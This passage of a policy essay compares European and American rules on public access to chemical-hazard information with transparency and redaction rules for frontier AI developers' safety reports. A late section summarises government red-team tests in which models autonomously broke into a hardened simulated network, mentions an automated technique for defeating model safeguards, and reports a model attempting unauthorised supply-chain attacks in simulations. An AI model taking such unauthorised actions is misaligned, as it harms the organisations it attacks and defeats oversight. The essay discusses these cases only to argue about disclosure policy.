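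Suppose a woman lives near the invented site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and wants to see its inventory of substances. She writes to the authority that supervises the site, not to the company. The authority has one month to answer. It can take a second month if the material is bulky or complicated, but it must explain the delay before the first month ends. If her request is too vague, the authority must ask her to narrow it and help her do so. If it knows another authority has the inventory, it must pass the request on or tell her where to send it.

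The authority can charge a reasonable amount for copies, but a requester can read the documents at its office for free. The authority can refuse a request for reasons on a fixed list, including public security and commercial confidentiality. If it refuses, it must still release whatever it can separate from the protected parts, give its reasons and tell the requester how to appeal. The first appeal, to an authority or an independent body, must be quick and either free or cheap. After that, the requester can go to a court or a similar independent body, whose final decision binds the authority.

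Article 22 of Seveso III requires authorities to release the information they hold under the directive to anyone who asks by the same procedure, subject to the same exceptions. For upper-tier sites, Article 14 specifically lists the safety report and the inventory as available on request. The neighbour would probably learn more from the inventory, because it gives the quantities that the public hazard statement leaves out. People near a lower-tier site have no safety report to request, but they can ask for the operator's notification, which also gives the quantities.

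### What counts as environmental information

The directive's definition of environmental information covers the state of air, water, soil, land and living things. It also covers whatever affects them or is likely to, such as substances, energy, noise and waste, along with the policies and activities behind those effects and the economic analysis used to justify them. It includes human health and safety only so far as the environment, or something acting through it, affects people.

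This definition can cover documents that don't look environmental. An Irish campaign group used it to request records of cabinet discussions about greenhouse gas emissions. An Albanian group asked the European Investment Bank for information on a project and complained to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee, which reviews whether governments comply with the convention. The committee found no breach because the bank eventually released the information, but it judged that the bank had interpreted "environmental information" too narrowly for loan agreements.

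The table applies the definition to some documents about chemical sites and AI. The entries on AI models are interpretations, not rulings.

| Information | Environmental? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of the chlorine site | Yes | Escaping chlorine would pollute the air and, through it, harm people |
| Electricity and water used by a data centre | Almost certainly | Both affect natural resources directly |
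| Energy used to train a model | Very probably | Energy is on the directive's own list |
| Test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen | Doubtful | A pathogen could spread through air or water, but the test is several steps away from any release |
| Test of whether a model can break into a hospital's computers | Probably not | The harm to patients wouldn't come through the environment |

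So Aarhus covers the machines that run a model much better than it covers what the model could help someone do.

### People who don't know there is anything to ask

A right to request documents is of little use to people who don't know they are in danger. The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with this problem in two Italian cases under a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights.

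In *Guerra and Others v Italy* (1998), the applicants were forty women from Manfredonia, a town about a kilometre from a factory that made fertiliser and other chemicals. In September 1976, an explosion at the factory released gas containing arsenic, and 150 people went to hospital. In 1988 Italy classified the factory as high-risk under its law implementing the first Seveso directive. That law required the authorities to tell residents about the hazard and what to do in an accident, but they had not done so.

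The women lost their claim under the freedom to receive information. The court held that this freedom stops a government from blocking information that others want to share, but doesn't oblige it to collect and publish information itself. They won under the right to respect for private and family life, because until the factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994, the authorities had left them without the information they needed to judge the risk of staying in the town. Each received 10 million lire, about 5,000 euros.

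*Cannavacciuolo and Others v Italy* (2025) concerned a much larger area, the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires") in Campania, where criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. About 2.9 million people live there, in 90 municipalities. The court found that Italy had violated the right to life by responding too slowly to a danger it knew about. It did not require the applicants to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness. It also held that a problem on this scale called for a comprehensive effort to inform the public, but the authorities had kept some of the information under state secrecy for long periods. The court gave Italy two years to draw up a strategy, with independent monitoring and a public information platform.

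Both judgments depend on a known danger in a definite place. In the 2025 case, the court turned away people who lived outside the municipalities on the government's official list. Patients worried that somebody might use a model to attack their hospital would have trouble getting a hearing. But the judgments might matter if a developer reported to a government that a particular group was in serious danger and the government said nothing. Officials could then have a duty to warn people even if no AI law required it, though this argument is untested for AI.

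### Information that only a company holds

The neighbour can obtain the inventory because the operator had to give it to an authority. If the operator had kept it in its own files, she would have no right to it under the Aarhus Convention.

Mason (2010), in *Information Disclosure and Environmental Rights*, considers the Aarhus Convention's weak requirements for private companies one of its main weaknesses. Public authorities must disclose information, but governments need only "encourage" private operators to inform the public about their environmental impact. Mason attributes the difference to the politics of the 1990s, when Western governments and lenders were promoting free markets in Eastern Europe and disclosure seemed a matter for companies to decide themselves. The convention opens with everyone's right to live in an adequate environment, yet many of the businesses that damage the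 environment have no direct duty under it.

Norwegian law lets people request environmental information directly from private companies. In 2008 Norway proposed a similar right under the convention, but the EU vetoed it.

The gap Mason describes is narrower where the law makes companies report to the state. The convention requires governments to ensure that public authorities receive enough information about environmentally significant activities, and the public can then request it. Seveso III does this thoroughly by requiring operators to file long documents they would otherwise keep private.

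Some companies also count as public authorities. A digest of environmental rulings by the Court of Justice of the EU (2018) includes a case about privatised English water companies. The court ruled that a company qualifies if national law gives it special powers that ordinary businesses lack, or if it provides public services related to the environment and the state controls how it does so. Frontier developers don't meet either test, because they have no special powers and selling a chatbot isn't an environmental service, even though the European Commission can now fine them and order them to reduce a risk.

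### How requests fare

In a report for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, Hafen (2025) describes requests that officials answer late, overcharge for or wrongly refuse. Moldova's weather and water service asked for the equivalent of 35,700 euros for data on one river. A Spanish authority charged 2.05 euros a page for copies that cost 3 cents at a local shop. Officials also often decide that information isn't environmental, which lets them apply weaker rules. A campaigning organisation chose these examples, so they don't show how often requests go wrong.

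Hafen has better figures on delays and refusals. France's commission on access to administrative documents cut its average reply time from 211 days in 2019 to 32 in 2023 by dealing with environmental cases first, so at least some of the delay was due to its priorities. In 2024 the European Commission refused all access in just over 20 per cent of cases, gave partial access in 47 per cent and full access in about a third. These figures cover documents on every subject, so they are a fair guide to what someone asking about an AI model might expect.

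People who lose at national level can complain to the Compliance Committee for free, but they may wait a long time. The committee took until July 2025 to issue draft findings on a 2019 complaint about Swedish records on a pesticide. Martins reports in *Aarhus Convention*, an article the Bureau published in July 2026, that the committee's volunteer lawyers have a record number of cases and that governments are falling short on the voluntary contributions that fund the convention's work. Martins thinks some governments are underpaying to weaken a body that criticises them. That may be true, but the wider crisis of cooperation at the United Nations, which Martins also mentions, could explain part of the shortfall.

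The EU's own record is mixed. In *Where transparency protects the climate*, written for the campaign group Transparency International EU, Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) counts five findings of non-compliance against the EU. All five concern taking part in decisions or going to court, and none concern access to information. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov also accuses the Commission of stalling decisions and restricting funding at the convention's November 2025 meeting. Two months earlier, the legal charity ClientEarth had sued the Commission over a December 2024 decision that limits access to certain official documents.

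### Requesting a frontier developer's model report

Suppose the neighbour now wants the full model report of the invented developer, which has signed the EU's code of practice. She has no right to demand it from the company, but the AI Office has a copy, so she can apply for it under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents. EU citizens and residents can use this law to request any document the EU institutions hold, including those sent by companies. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can give itself 15 more. If it refuses, she can ask it to reconsider, then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

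Under the rules, this is faster than an Aarhus request, but she would probably get less out of it. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They must do this "in accordance with Union or national law", which suggests that the article doesn't override the general right of access, but it gives officials another argument for refusing. Recital 167, in the Act's preamble, adds public and national security to the interests they should protect, with the aim of helping authorities trust one another enough to cooperate. The EU's courts have also let the Commission presume that some whole classes of files, such as merger papers, are confidential, and it could try to extend this presumption to model reports. The neighbour can expect little more than the summary the developer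 has already published, perhaps with a few pages of the full version.

A general-purpose model's energy consumption might be easier to get. The AI Act requires the model's technical documentation to include a known or estimated figure. Energy use is environmental information, so she could rely on her stronger Aarhus rights. But a developer has to hand over this documentation only when an authority requests it. If the AI Office has never requested it, the office doesn't hold the figure and can refuse her request for that reason.

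In California she would fail sooner, because the state doesn't receive a full model report. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from the version they publish, but according to AGORA they must keep the unredacted text for five years. The state's public records law doesn't cover the risk summaries and incident reports that developers file, or reports by employees.

The vetoed SB 1047 would also have closed its records to the public, but would have let the attorney general read the unredacted audit report on request. Under SB 53, a Californian who suspects that a published report leaves out something important can't get the full text or be sure that any official has seen it.

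### Data centres, where Aarhus already applies

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, do have neighbours. They use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators of centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and waste heat to a European database. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a commentary by British barristers, concludes that these figures are almost certainly environmental information under the convention. But the public can see only national and EU totals, because the 2024 regulation that set up the database requires the Commission and the member states to keep each centre's figures confidential.

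*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces the origin of that clause. The Commission's December 2023 draft provided only for publishing the data in aggregated form. In the consultation that followed, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same article classifying all data on individual centres as confidential. The final text, published in March 2024, contained it almost word for word. The Commission told the reporters that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

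Microsoft argued that electricity figures would show competitors which local markets were growing, and that traffic figures could help attackers work out how to overwhelm a site. The second reason is serious for data traffic but has little bearing on water figures. Landmark Chambers notes that the Commission relied only on commercial confidentiality, not on the convention's exception for public security.

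The legal objection is that the clause decides every request in advance. Landmark Chambers cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that authorities must weigh the interests in each case. It also cites the Compliance Committee's finding against Slovakia for declaring whole categories of nuclear information confidential. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules. Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* reports that members of the European Parliament have written to the Commission to object.

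According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, Commission officials fear that operators would stop reporting if the public could see each centre's figures. Yet even with secrecy guaranteed, only 36 per cent of eligible centres, about 770, had reported. Perhaps even fewer would have reported without the guarantee, but reporting is compulsory, and the usual remedy when companies ignore a legal duty is to enforce it.

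Charis Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, asked the Commission in July 2025 for its data on centres in Greece, a country short of water. The reply was due on 28 July, but on 31 July the Commission extended the deadline to 19 August, which it also missed. When it answered, it cited the confidentiality clause. In February 2026 Papaevangelou asked for the figures with each centre's name replaced by a number, and the Commission again extended its deadline, to 9 April. Replacing names with numbers would protect operators well in data covering the whole EU, but less well in data for a country with only a handful of large centres.

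Lighthouse Reports sent requests to all 27 member states for *Data Centre Silence* (2026). *Are Europe's data centres hiding their water use?* (The News International, 2026) reports that many authorities refused because they didn't hold the information or considered it confidential. In the Netherlands, one of the more open countries, 44 of 186 large centres had published their electricity use and 47 their water use. The official Dutch list has only 104 centres (Gore-Langton, *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret*, 2026), while the figure of 186 comes from the industry's association. An authority can't release figures for a centre that never reported, so part of the problem would remain even if the EU dropped the secrecy clause.

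The Commission has since published efficiency ratings for data centres. These don't show how much water a proposed centre would take from a village, because a very efficient centre can still be enormous. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) announced a complaint on 30 September. Because of the committee's backlog, a decision could take years. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) report that the EU expects to triple its data-centre capacity within five years. In the meantime, people have to rely on estimates, such as those for thousands of projects that Schmidt and Joyner published in *Revealed* on 3 December.

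### What a right to ask about AI would need

Legislators could copy most of the Aarhus procedure for AI. Deadlines, written reasons, partial release and an inexpensive appeal work the same way for documents about a language model as for documents about a chlorine tank. Legislators would need a new definition of what people can ask for, since most of a model report isn't environmental information. The definition could cover information about severe risks from a model and the measures taken against them.

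Letting people apply without giving a reason is harder to copy for frontier AI. Residents don't have to justify themselves to an official, but an authority that releases a document to them can't refuse it to a competitor or a criminal. Any released version of a model report would therefore have to leave out some test results and details of safeguards. Applicants would then need someone independent, with permission to read the full text, to check that officials had removed only those parts.

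A right to request information from a public body works only if that body holds the information. In the EU, a public body already holds it, and the simplest reform would be to state in the AI Act that Article 78 doesn't justify refusing a request without examining it. The American states would first have to require developers to file their full reports, perhaps with the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Norway's approach, in which people ask companies directly, wouldn't require filing. But the company would then be the first to decide which of its information is secret, so a quick and independent appeal would matter even more.

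If every developer filed its full report with one office, that office would be an attractive target for spies. A state could avoid this by borrowing a rule from Directive 2003/4/EC, which also covers information that someone else physically stores on an authority's behalf. The state could apply that rule to the unredacted reports that developers already have to keep. The documents would stay on the company's premises, and the office would request the relevant pages only when someone asked for them.

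## Deciding what to keep secret

Information that helps neighbours understand how a tank could leak can also help a saboteur. To deal with this, European law lets authorities refuse requests for information only for reasons on a closed list, and requires them to weigh each case. It also bars companies from using commercial secrecy to hide what they release into the environment.

### Grounds for refusal

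*Directive 2003/4/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) lets an authority refuse a request because of the request itself, for example if it is manifestly unreasonable or concerns an unfinished document. An authority can also refuse if disclosure "would adversely affect" one of eight interests. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Protected interest | Example | Can it keep emissions secret? |
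|---|---|---|
| Public security, defence or international relations | The position of the valves that stop a leak | Yes |
| Justice and fair trials | Evidence in a prosecution after an accident | Yes |
| Intellectual property | A study protected by copyright | Yes |
| Commercial or industrial confidentiality | The recipe for a product | No |
| An authority's confidential proceedings | Minutes of a closed meeting | No |
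| Personal data | The name of an injured worker | No |
| People who supplied information voluntarily | A resident who reported a smell | No |
| The environment that the information describes | The nesting sites of a rare bird | No |

Officials must read these grounds narrowly and, in every case, weigh the public interest in disclosure against the interest in refusing. Suppose a woman living near the invented chlorine site asks for two documents. The first shows which valves stop a leak and who can reach them at night. She would gain little from it and a saboteur might gain a lot, so the authority can reasonably refuse. The second gives the distance a gas cloud could travel. A saboteur might want that too, but the woman needs it to judge whether her children's school is in danger, so the balance favours release.

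According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU lawmaking, a European Commission review found that some national laws had unduly added their own grounds to the directive's list of exceptions. The review also found that the relationship between those exceptions and the access rules in other EU laws was sometimes unclear. The same difficulty arises with the secrecy clauses for AI models and data centres.

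The rule on emissions is stronger in the directive than in the Aarhus Convention. The convention applies it only to commercial confidentiality, and only to emissions information "relevant for the protection of the environment" (quoted in Dataharvest's 2021 training slides for journalists). The directive drops the relevance condition and extends the rule to four more grounds for refusal. Neither text applies the rule to public security, so a government with a convincing security case can still withhold emissions information, subject to the balancing test.

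Oddly, the directive still allows intellectual property as a reason to withhold information on emissions, so a company that can't call a study a trade secret might claim copyright instead. A parallel regulation for documents held by the EU's own institutions prevents this by putting disclosure of emissions ahead of commercial interests, including intellectual property.

### What counts as an emission

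Two pesticide cases tested how far the rule reaches. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided both on 23 November 2016 and summarised the judgments in *Press Release No 128/16* (2016).

In case C-442/14, a Dutch bee-protection association asked the national pesticide authority for 84 documents. The authority agreed to release 35, including laboratory studies of how the insecticide imidacloprid affects bees and measurements of residues in pollen and honey. Bayer, which held many of the authorisations, objected that this would infringe its copyright and expose confidential business information. In case C-673/13 P, two environmental groups asked the Commission for a German assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate. It withheld the part describing the chemical's impurities, its manufacturing process and the composition of finished products.

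The court held that emissions include pesticides sprayed on fields, not only releases from factories and power stations. The release must be actual or foreseeable "under normal or realistic conditions of use". The court excluded purely hypothetical releases, giving the example of a test that used far more than the maximum authorised dose.

The court also held that the public must be able to check whether the authority assessed the emissions correctly. The rule therefore covers studies of residues, drift and long-term effects as well as the quantities emitted. But it doesn't cover everything with some link to an emission, however indirect, so the court sent the glyphosate case back to a lower court, which ruled for the Commission in 2018.

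These judgments concern substances that people release on purpose, so applying them to the chlorine site takes some inference. Chlorine that has escaped is plainly an emission, and the operator could not use commercial secrecy to stop an authority disclosing how much got out. A leak that hasn't happened is harder to classify. The operator would argue that an accident is the opposite of normal use and that any scenario is hypothetical. The neighbour could answer that Seveso III exists because such accidents are foreseeable. If the operator is right, the emissions rule helps the neighbour least before an accident, when she could still act on the information, though the ordinary balancing test would still apply.

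### An edited report in place of the secret one

Seveso III also guards against too much secrecy. If the authority withholds parts of an upper-tier site's safety report or inventory of substances, the operator must supply an edited version for the public. The operator can ask the authority to withhold parts for the reasons in the 2003 directive. The authority decides, and can also withhold parts on its own initiative.

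Struckl and Wood reproduce the minimum requirement for an edited safety report, which is that even a non-technical summary must include general information on the accident hazards and their potential effects on health and the environment. Neighbours of a site that stores chlorine may therefore be refused details such as which valve is weakest, but they must still be told that a gas cloud could reach them and what it would do to them.

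Struckl and Wood found that countries typically prepare a separate safety report for the public in advance, without the confidential data. Designated staff usually decide what to leave out, either case by case or under guidelines, rather than the inspectors, who know the site best. In at least one country, the civil protection authorities sometimes withhold some of what the publishing authority needs because of security concerns. For security reasons, another country has put no information online, although Seveso III requires the public hazard statement to be available electronically.

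That country's approach is hard to defend for the public statement, which mostly contains an address, the names of some chemicals and emergency instructions. A chemical plant is hard to hide, and a saboteur can find out what it makes more easily than an ordinary resident can. The case for secrecy is stronger when information about many sites is collected in one place, which worried the American government in the 1990s.

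### Worst-case scenarios in the United States

Under the Clean Air Act, American sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals had to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by June 1999. Each plan included a worst-case scenario, which stated how far a release could reach and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA had intended to put the plans online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national database would let terrorists rank plants by how many people an attack could kill. The EPA agreed to leave the scenarios off its website, but anyone could still request the whole set under freedom of information law and post it.

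Congress closed that gap in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The act exempted the scenarios from freedom of information law and set penalties for officials who disclosed them improperly. It also required most sites to hold a public meeting to explain what their plans meant for local people. A year later, federal rules set up reading rooms where visitors could read the scenarios on paper and take notes, but not make copies. Each visitor could see the scenarios for up to ten sites a month anywhere in the country, plus those for sites near their home or work.

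The limit lets a resident read the one or two scenarios they want, but slows a terrorist who wants thousands in order to compare targets. About 15,000 sites had filed plans, so one person reading ten a month would take 125 years to read them all. The limit does not stop an attacker who has already chosen a plant nearby. It also hampers researchers and campaigners who want to compare companies, and supporters of the public's right to know argued that such comparisons push firms to store smaller amounts of hazardous chemicals. A waterworks that replaces its chlorine with a safer disinfectant protects its neighbours from both accidents and attacks, with no need for secrecy.

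Access to the rest of the plans has changed several times. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EPA removed them from its website. In 2024, under President Biden, it issued a rule that gave people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a site the right to request hazard information from the company. It also launched an online search tool that left out the worst-case scenarios. In April 2025, under President Trump, the agency took the tool down, and it has since moved to roll back the 2024 rule. The 1999 restrictions on the scenarios stayed in place throughout.

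### France after Saint-Quentin-Fallavier

On 26 June 2015 a delivery driver murdered his employer, then drove a van into a gas plant at Saint-Quentin-Fallavier, near Lyon, and tried to blow it up. The plant was a lower-tier Seveso establishment. Less than three weeks later, saboteurs set fire to two storage tanks at a petrochemical site near Marseille.

The French government ordered tighter security at Seveso sites and reconsidered what its local offices were putting online. Instructions to officials in 2016 and 2017 sorted information about hazardous sites by how useful it would be to an attacker. Officials could release harmless information to anyone. They could let people with a good reason, such as nearby residents, read more sensitive details under supervision but not take copies away. They kept the most sensitive material to themselves.

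As in the American reading rooms, people can learn information without being able to pass on an exact copy. But the Saint-Quentin-Fallavier attacker knew the plant because he made deliveries there, so restricting documents would not have stopped him. Tighter rules might still hinder an outsider, but they also keep information from residents. After the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen burned in 2019, critics argued that the instructions had left residents knowing too little about the site.

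### Redaction in the AI laws

AI developers decide for themselves what to remove from the documents they publish. Measure 10.2 of the EU's code of practice lets them remove material for commercial and safety reasons, but the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code does not require them to mark where they removed something or explain why.

California's SB 53 has stricter rules on explaining redactions. AGORA's text of the law allows redactions "necessary to protect" trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must keep the unredacted original and, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, describe the character of each redaction and justify it.

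| Question | Seveso III safety report | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to remove? | The authority, often at the operator's request | The developer | The developer |
| Must they weigh the public interest? | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Must they explain a removal? | Yes, when refusing a request | Not stated | Yes, as far as secrecy permits |
| Who has the full text? | The operator and the authority | The developer and the AI Office | The developer |

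The California rule requires large developers to justify redactions, but they have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Leaving information out of a summary does not count as a redaction, so a developer that writes a brief enough summary may have nothing to justify. The EU code has a similar weakness because it also asks for summaries.

SB 53 offers a partial remedy by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that reported nine reassuring tests and left out a frightening tenth could well be misleading. But the law lets the developer defend itself by arguing that it acted reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general would also need some reason to suspect that the tenth test existed.

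Neither AI regime has an equivalent of the emissions rule, so a developer can in principle call almost any fact a trade secret. A comparable rule would bar developers from citing commercial secrecy, though not security, to withhold information about what a model has done, or could foreseeably do, to people outside the company. Developers could still keep the model's architecture and training details confidential, which are most of what competitors want.

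### A secret about a target and a secret about a weapon

The American and French restrictions were meant to stop attackers from choosing a target or finding its weak points. Someone who learns that a chlorine tank is poorly guarded still has to travel there, get past the fence and avoid arrest. The information is useful only at that site, which the owner can protect in other ways.

Security is a stronger reason for withholding parts of a model report than parts of an industrial site's safety report. If a company published the exact wording that defeats its model's safeguards, anyone with an account could use it from home, against victims of their choice. The same is true of laboratory steps that a model worked out during a test. A reading room would protect such material poorly, because one visitor could memorize it and pass it on.

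But an AI secret can also stop being dangerous sooner. A chlorine tank may stay in the same place for thirty years, while a developer can sometimes block a trick within days, after which a description of it is mostly of historical interest. This is less true of a model whose weights have been published, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have. It isn't true at all of a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, which works just as well ten years later.

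Developers could also abuse the security argument to keep facts secret that give nobody any new means of causing harm. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model. Legislators could apply the same limit to redactions, so that a developer could not cite security to withhold something already in textbooks.

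### Publishing the result and withholding the method

These differences suggest a rule under which an AI developer would publish the result of each important test, the type of safeguard it relies on and the risk that remains, but withhold the methods someone could use to cause harm. The invented developer would publish "testers got past both safeguards in 2 of 40 attempts" but not the testers' instructions to the model.

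The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, came close to this in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim was to see whether models could find and use a route by themselves.

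*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI cautioned that the models' safeguards were off, no human or AI defenders responded, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting point than intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. However, larger budgets, better tools or human guidance could have improved the results.

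AISI published some information about the method. Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, using knowledge of cryptography and operating systems. This helps defenders because it shows that the models did original research instead of following a known recipe. Nothing in Zorz's account would let a reader repeat the attack. The rule therefore needs to allow a general description of the method and restrict only details that a reader could reuse.

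The caveats also belong with the result. Without them, "every completed run" could suggest that the models on sale can break into any company, which the test doesn't show. Because the test ran with the safeguards off, it also can't show how much risk remains in the public product. Measuring that would require testing the protected version.

The overdose test that the Court of Justice called hypothetical is a weak comparison for a test without safeguards, though OpenAI might raise it as an objection. Farmers rarely have a reason to spray far more pesticide than the label allows, but criminals have a strong reason to get round a model's safeguards. A thief who stole the model could remove them, and some approved customers already get versions with looser safeguards. This strengthens the case for giving each version its own line in the public hazard statement.

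Other cases are harder to sort:

- **A result that shows criminals what is worth trying.** Publishing the $168 figure might encourage someone. But an attacker with access to a capable model can find out by trying, while a hospital that hasn't heard the figure may not see any reason to spend more on security. In biology, a result could reveal which step of a dangerous process the model helps with most. The public version should name only the broad field.
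- **A known weakness in a type of safeguard.** In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly published protein models was effective, but might not last if someone trained the model further. This tells a misuser what to do next. However, anyone skilled enough to do it would probably think of it, and developers deciding whether to publish a model need to know.
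- **A method that other developers need.** In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated way to defeat the best-defended models. A company can't easily protect its model from a technique it has never seen, so withholding the details from everyone would leave safeguards weak. Testers can give them privately to other developers and publish only the finding.
- **A description that works as a method.** AISI has also tested whether AI agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information about them. The better agents become at this, the less a company gains by publishing a description of a dangerous tool and withholding the tool itself.

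The rebuilding problem is the most troubling for the rule because the boundary between a result and a method can move. A paragraph that was harmless in 2024 might give a capable model enough to work from in 2027. Whoever applies the rule should therefore test doubtful passages by giving them to a current model, in a secure setting and with its safeguards off, to see how much of the method it can rebuild.

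### When secrecy hides bad news

A company that applies this rule to its own documents would be tempted to withhold embarrassing results. It could call them part of the method, or argue that publishing a high failure rate would weaken a safeguard by attracting attackers. It could also run a weak test and publish the good score. Readers who can't see the method couldn't tell whether the model was safe or the test was easy. For emissions, the Court of Justice avoided this problem by opening the underlying studies to the public. The sorting rule can't do that, which is its most serious weakness.

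Part of the remedy is to report the effort behind a test along with its result. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing power an AI agent can use changes the agent's measured ability. A developer can publish the budget, the number of attempts, the number of unfinished runs and the experience of the testers without explaining how anyone broke in. These facts make a weak test easier to spot, though they don't prove that a test was good.

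Results from outsiders help too. OpenAI's overview presented GPT-6 Astra as safer than an earlier model, but on 28 September AISI reported that in simulations the model attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both statements could be true, since they may describe different behaviour, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would have a more favourable view of the model's safety.

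Outsiders can't test everything, so a disclosure law would still need rules on redaction. The most useful rule would designate a reviewer. Under Seveso III, the operator proposes what to remove and the authority decides. The EU's AI Office already receives model reports and could decide on redactions in the same way if it had enough skilled staff. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. A reviewer from a security agency might be too ready to agree with the company, since officials seldom get blamed for what they keep secret. The law should therefore require the reviewer to weigh the public interest and should let outsiders appeal.

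Developers should give a reason for everything they remove, including what they leave out of a summary. Reasons are easy to neglect even where the law requires them. In February 2026 Transparency International EU asked the Commission about its closed meetings on changes to corporate climate and human rights reporting. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov complains that the answer was incomplete and partly redacted, with no justification. A form with a box for the reason behind each removal would make missing reasons easy to see, and officials could refuse to accept it until the developer had filled in every box.

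Many decisions to keep AI information secret would benefit from a review date, because the danger of releasing the information can fade. Directive 2003/4/EC sets a small precedent by requiring an authority that refuses to release unfinished material to name the body preparing it and estimate when it will be ready. Software researchers similarly tend to report a flaw privately and publish it after it is fixed. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far that practice could work for weaknesses in AI safeguards.

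For the invented developer, a published notice might read: "We removed about 600 words on how testers got past our cyber filter, because others could copy them. The AI Office read the full text on 3 November 2026 and agreed. It will decide by 3 May 2027 whether we can publish them." The notice reveals nothing that the published failure rate doesn't already. If the weakness remains on that date, the AI Office can extend the secrecy, but it must do so publicly and set a new date. For dangerous biology, it might keep extending the date indefinitely, and the public would then have to rely on the reviewer's judgement.

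## Checking that published information is true

A developer could give a reason for every passage it removed and still publish something false in the rest. A chemical company's statement can be false too. The operator of the invented chlorine site tells its neighbours that gas detectors close the valves automatically and that the tanks stand inside a sealed building. The neighbours cannot go in and look, so Seveso III makes officials responsible for checking.

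### Inspecting the chemical site

An upper-tier operator sends its safety report to the authority, which must examine it and tell the operator its conclusions. Inspectors also visit the site and must check that the report matches conditions there and that the public has received the information the law requires. At the chlorine site, they could set off a gas detector to see whether the valve closes. Within four months of a visit, they must tell the operator what to put right, and if they find an important breach, they must inspect again within six months. If an operator's precautions are seriously deficient, Article 19 requires the government to prohibit the site from operating.

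By default, inspectors visit upper-tier sites every 12 months and lower-tier sites every 36. An authority can use its own programme instead, based on how much harm each site could cause and how well its operator has complied, if that programme is at least as effective.

According to the European Commission's 2025 report on the directive, authorities inspected 65 per cent of upper-tier sites at least once a year from 2019 to 2022, down from 69 per cent in the previous period. They inspected 86 per cent of lower-tier sites at least every three years, up from 65 per cent. Several governments blamed the pandemic for less frequent visits. The Commission says the other upper-tier sites, roughly 1,700, came under risk-based programmes, so authorities did not necessarily neglect them. It gives no such explanation for the remaining 14 per cent of lower-tier sites, though some of those visits may have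 been late.

In the same four years, nine countries prohibited 67 sites from operating, 0.6 per cent of the total. The other 18 countries reported no prohibitions. Their plants may have been safe, or their inspectors may have been reluctant to close an employer, and it is impossible to tell which from the figures. Governments also supply these figures themselves, and the Commission found some mistakes in their answers on public information. It has six legal proceedings open against countries for failing to write the directive into national law correctly.

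The public statement gives the date of the last visit, which lets residents check on the inspectors as well as the company. A neighbour who reads "14 April 2026" this December knows the authority has kept to the yearly interval. If the date were in 2021, she could ask whether the authority had a reason based on risk or had fallen behind. But the date does not show whether the inspectors found any faults.

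### Who publishes and who checks

How the statement is published also affects how well anyone checks it. The table uses Struckl and Wood's survey of 25 countries.

| Who publishes | Countries | Effect on uniformity | Quality control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 8 | Texts can differ from site to site unless inspectors press for a common standard | Inspectors can check the text on a visit or when they assess the safety report |
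| Operator with an authority | 6 | Mixed, since the authority is local in five of the six | Depends on how they divide the work |
| Authorities alone | 11 | Greatest where one national body publishes everything, as in four countries | The authority selects or edits information from the operator |

In countries that use a national website, the operator's upload counts as proof that it has met its duty to publish, and officials do not check compliance with that duty any further. An official can therefore confirm that the operator has described its safeguards without anyone comparing the description with the industrial site. Inspectors may still find an error when they examine the safety report. Struckl and Wood found no specific procedure for checking that text written by operators or local bodies follows official guidance.

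Struckl and Wood don't rank the arrangements, because each depends on national law and custom. When the operator publishes, the writer and the checker are different organisations, which is an advantage they don't discuss. An authority that publishes its own text has little reason to look for mistakes in it. One country told the workshop that it had nothing to evaluate because its operators had no duty to publish.

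### What supports an AI developer's report

Frontier developers write and publish their own reports, much as operators do in the first group of countries, but no inspector visits them on a schedule.

| Check | Seveso III | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the full risk document? | The authority, which must examine it | The AI Office, from companies that signed the code | Nobody outside the company, unless an investigator obtains it |
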